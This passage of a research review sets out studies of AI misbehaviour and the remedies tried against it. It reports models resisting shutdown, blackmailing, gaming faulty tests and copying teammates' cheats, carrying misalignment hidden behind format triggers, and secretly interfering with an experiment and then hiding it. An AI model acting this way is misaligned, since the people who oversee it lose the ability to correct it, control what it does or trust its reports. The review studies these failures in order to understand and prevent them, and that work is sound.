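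In one of the settings, recent Claude models almost never disobeyed the user without a goal conflict, so the conflict was close to a necessary condition there. Their motive for disobeying may have been harmless, though, since they often withheld an email to ask the user for clarification. Across the study, the models behaved much the same whether or not misconduct would achieve anything. This is some evidence that they were responding to the story more than planning carefully toward a result.

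### Cheating that turned into wider misalignment

Removing every goal conflict and threat from a real deployment would be hard, but developers have more control over training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues looked for a cause of misbehavior there. They trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training program that the models could pass by cheating. The models learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, including attempting sabotage. The researchers then tried several remedies.

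The most direct remedy was to stop the models from learning to cheat, which also prevented the wider misalignment. To do this, developers have to find the flaws in their training tasks before the models learn to exploit them.

Another approach was to let the cheating happen and add ordinary safety training afterward. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that this eliminated the misbehavior in tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. Safety training on a more varied set of situations worked better.

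One remedy was to tell the models during training that cheating was allowed. They went on cheating, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with other kinds of bad behavior, and that permission weakens this association. Anthropic has begun to use this method, called inoculation prompting, in training Claude.

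Cheating was therefore necessary for this pathway, but most of the harm also depended on the models learning to cheat against instructions or without permission. In Mackie's terms, the cheating was an INUS condition. Developers could prevent most of the harm by removing either part, and changing an instruction is much easier than finding every flaw in thousands of tasks. But cheating is not necessary for every pathway to this kind of misalignment, since other researchers have produced it by training models to write insecure code.

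Dubiński and colleagues also found that some of these remedies can hide misalignment without removing it. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of standard test questions. When they asked it to answer in a format that resembled the code, the rate rose to 25 percent.

Inoculation can have the same weakness. In one experiment, training GPT-4.1 on examples that matched Adolf Hitler's biography led it to identify itself as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used a particular format. Adding an instruction during training to "adopt an unexpected character" reduced the rate to nearly zero in most training runs. But when the same instruction appeared in a later test, the rate rose to nearly 100 percent, and an instruction *never* to adopt such characters sometimes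 led the model to identify itself as Hitler too.

Repeating the original test would not have revealed this, because the test didn't include the trigger. Developers who don't know which training examples caused a problem may not know which triggers to try.

Anthropic's method may leave less hidden misalignment than these small experiments did. Its models trained on their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning, and each feature reduced hidden misalignment when tested separately by Dubiński and colleagues. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers, for example, cut the rate of misalignment under a trigger from 21.6 to 11.6 percent. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues used.

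### Why some models resisted being shut down

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, reported in 2025 that several models had interfered with their own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the full set of tests. Palisade gave 13 models a series of math problems, and the models entered a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that using the command again would shut the model down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got around the shutdown and kept answering problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

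The models that resisted shutdown had a task to finish, and nobody had told them that the shutdown mattered more. Many people saw their resistance as a sign of self-preservation. When Palisade told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 percent of runs. A clearer version of the instruction reduced Grok 4's resistance only to 67 percent, while telling it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced it to 2 percent.

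Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that it was sometimes unsure what it was supposed to do. In some of its reasoning, it treated the warning as part of the puzzle. When the researchers told the models that shutdown took priority and that they should comply by continuing to use the command, Gemini, o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini all stopped resisting. They still did not resist when told that a newer model would replace them. The researchers also removed the conflict entirely by asking the models to shut down only after finishing the task, and all three complied every time.

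In DeepMind's test, the model therefore resisted shutdown only when the shutdown conflicted with its task and its instructions were unclear. A threat of replacement was not sufficient to cause resistance, although it had been enough for Claude Opus 4 to resort to blackmail. A condition that is sufficient in one setting may have no effect in another where the model has different instructions and options.

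A later replication supports DeepMind's explanation. In a one-week project published by BlueDot Impact, an organization that runs AI safety courses, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 percent of 100 runs with one of Palisade's prompts. With instructions like DeepMind's, it resisted in none of another 100 runs. Neither test included Grok 4, the model that resisted most.

Thorstad argues that these results give little support to the idea that future systems would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe. The study covered one harmless task, and clear instructions eliminated most of the resistance in every model except Grok 4. This is a fair criticism of the claim that models have a survival instinct. But Carlsmith's argument for power-seeking doesn't require one, because a system can resist shutdown simply to finish its work. Clear instructions remove that motive only if the person writing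 them foresees the conflict and the model follows them.

A model might also interfere with a shutdown because of a general reluctance to harm other agents. University of California researchers suggested this as a possible explanation after models in their study acted to preserve *other* models (Fortune, 2026). An instruction that covers only a model's own shutdown might not prevent such interference.

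### Cheating copied from a teammate

A model that follows its instructions when working alone may stop following them in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80 percent of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

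In several team experiments with gpt-5.6-luna, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Vaid varied what the record contained.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
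| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet a third of the agents who then saw the cheat still cheated, and in other experiments most agents copied a cheat labeled as rejected. Acceptance made copying much more likely, but agents also copied without it. They likely did so partly because a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the faulty test. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

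Agents didn't need to see an example of cheating to cheat, either. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing one. Only four of 68 team agents cheated when the record was empty and they weren't told this.

When agents could see an accepted cheat, the causes of cheating overlapped so much that removing one had little effect. In one experiment, 81 of 84 agents cheated when they saw the cheat, its label and the sentence about acceptance. Removing the label reduced this to 74, and removing the sentence reduced it to 68. An investigator who tested the causes separately could easily underestimate their combined effect.

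Only the faulty test was necessary throughout, partly by definition, because Vaid counted an agent as cheating only if it passed that test. An organization can correct a faulty test once somebody notices the fault. Telling agents about the fault without correcting it helped less, cutting copying from 86 to 44 percent in the older GPT-4.1 but only from 95 to 81 percent in gpt-5.6-luna.

Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. When the cheat had no label, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. When the warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated anyway. In another experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings.

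Cheating could also spread through a large group. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, when agents stayed in the same conversation for a new problem, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

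Exposure to an accepted cheat did not lead every model to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result may not hold for Claude models in general, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier one, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

### Newer models and real deployments

Some of the 2025 results no longer describe current models. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic says its models have not blackmailed anyone in the original test since Claude Haiku 4.5. But low scores need checking, because the test's automatic scoring can miss subtle attempts. Thomson, a researcher who examined the scoring, found that it counts blackmail only if the model mentions its leverage directly in an email to the victim.

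*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces Claude's misbehavior in tests mainly to Anthropic's safety training, which used mostly ordinary chats and so hadn't taught Claude how to behave as an agent. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations like those in the tests, but the rate of misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

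Training on situations similar to the original tests did not reduce misbehavior in quite different tests. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which people faced ethical dilemmas and Claude advised them, worked about as well on the original tests and better on a broader one. This suggests that the researchers had fixed part of a general cause of misbehavior. Removing the threat or the goal conflict would only have reduced the incentive to misbehave in one scenario.

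A model that has stopped blackmailing people can still override them in a different situation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models in a simulated AI laboratory where the model had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did so in 200 runs. But several of those ten often blocked or changed the experiment openly, including Claude Opus 4.6, which did so in 13 of 20 runs.

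These rates are a poor guide to how often models misbehave in real use. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, and they adjusted the scenario while testing particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's output raised the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs. The model secretly interfered in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so treating the scenario as a possible test doesn't clearly explain the interference. Uuk and colleagues found that artificial settings weaken most evidence on loss of control.

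The July intrusion at Hugging Face offers some support for the experiments' findings. One OpenAI agent went ahead because a second agent told it to, which resembles the behavior of the teammates in Vaid's study. Nobody has rerun the incident without the second agent, so we don't know whether its instruction was necessary. The closest thing to a removal experiment is OpenAI's later test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, but that test changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change made the model behave better.
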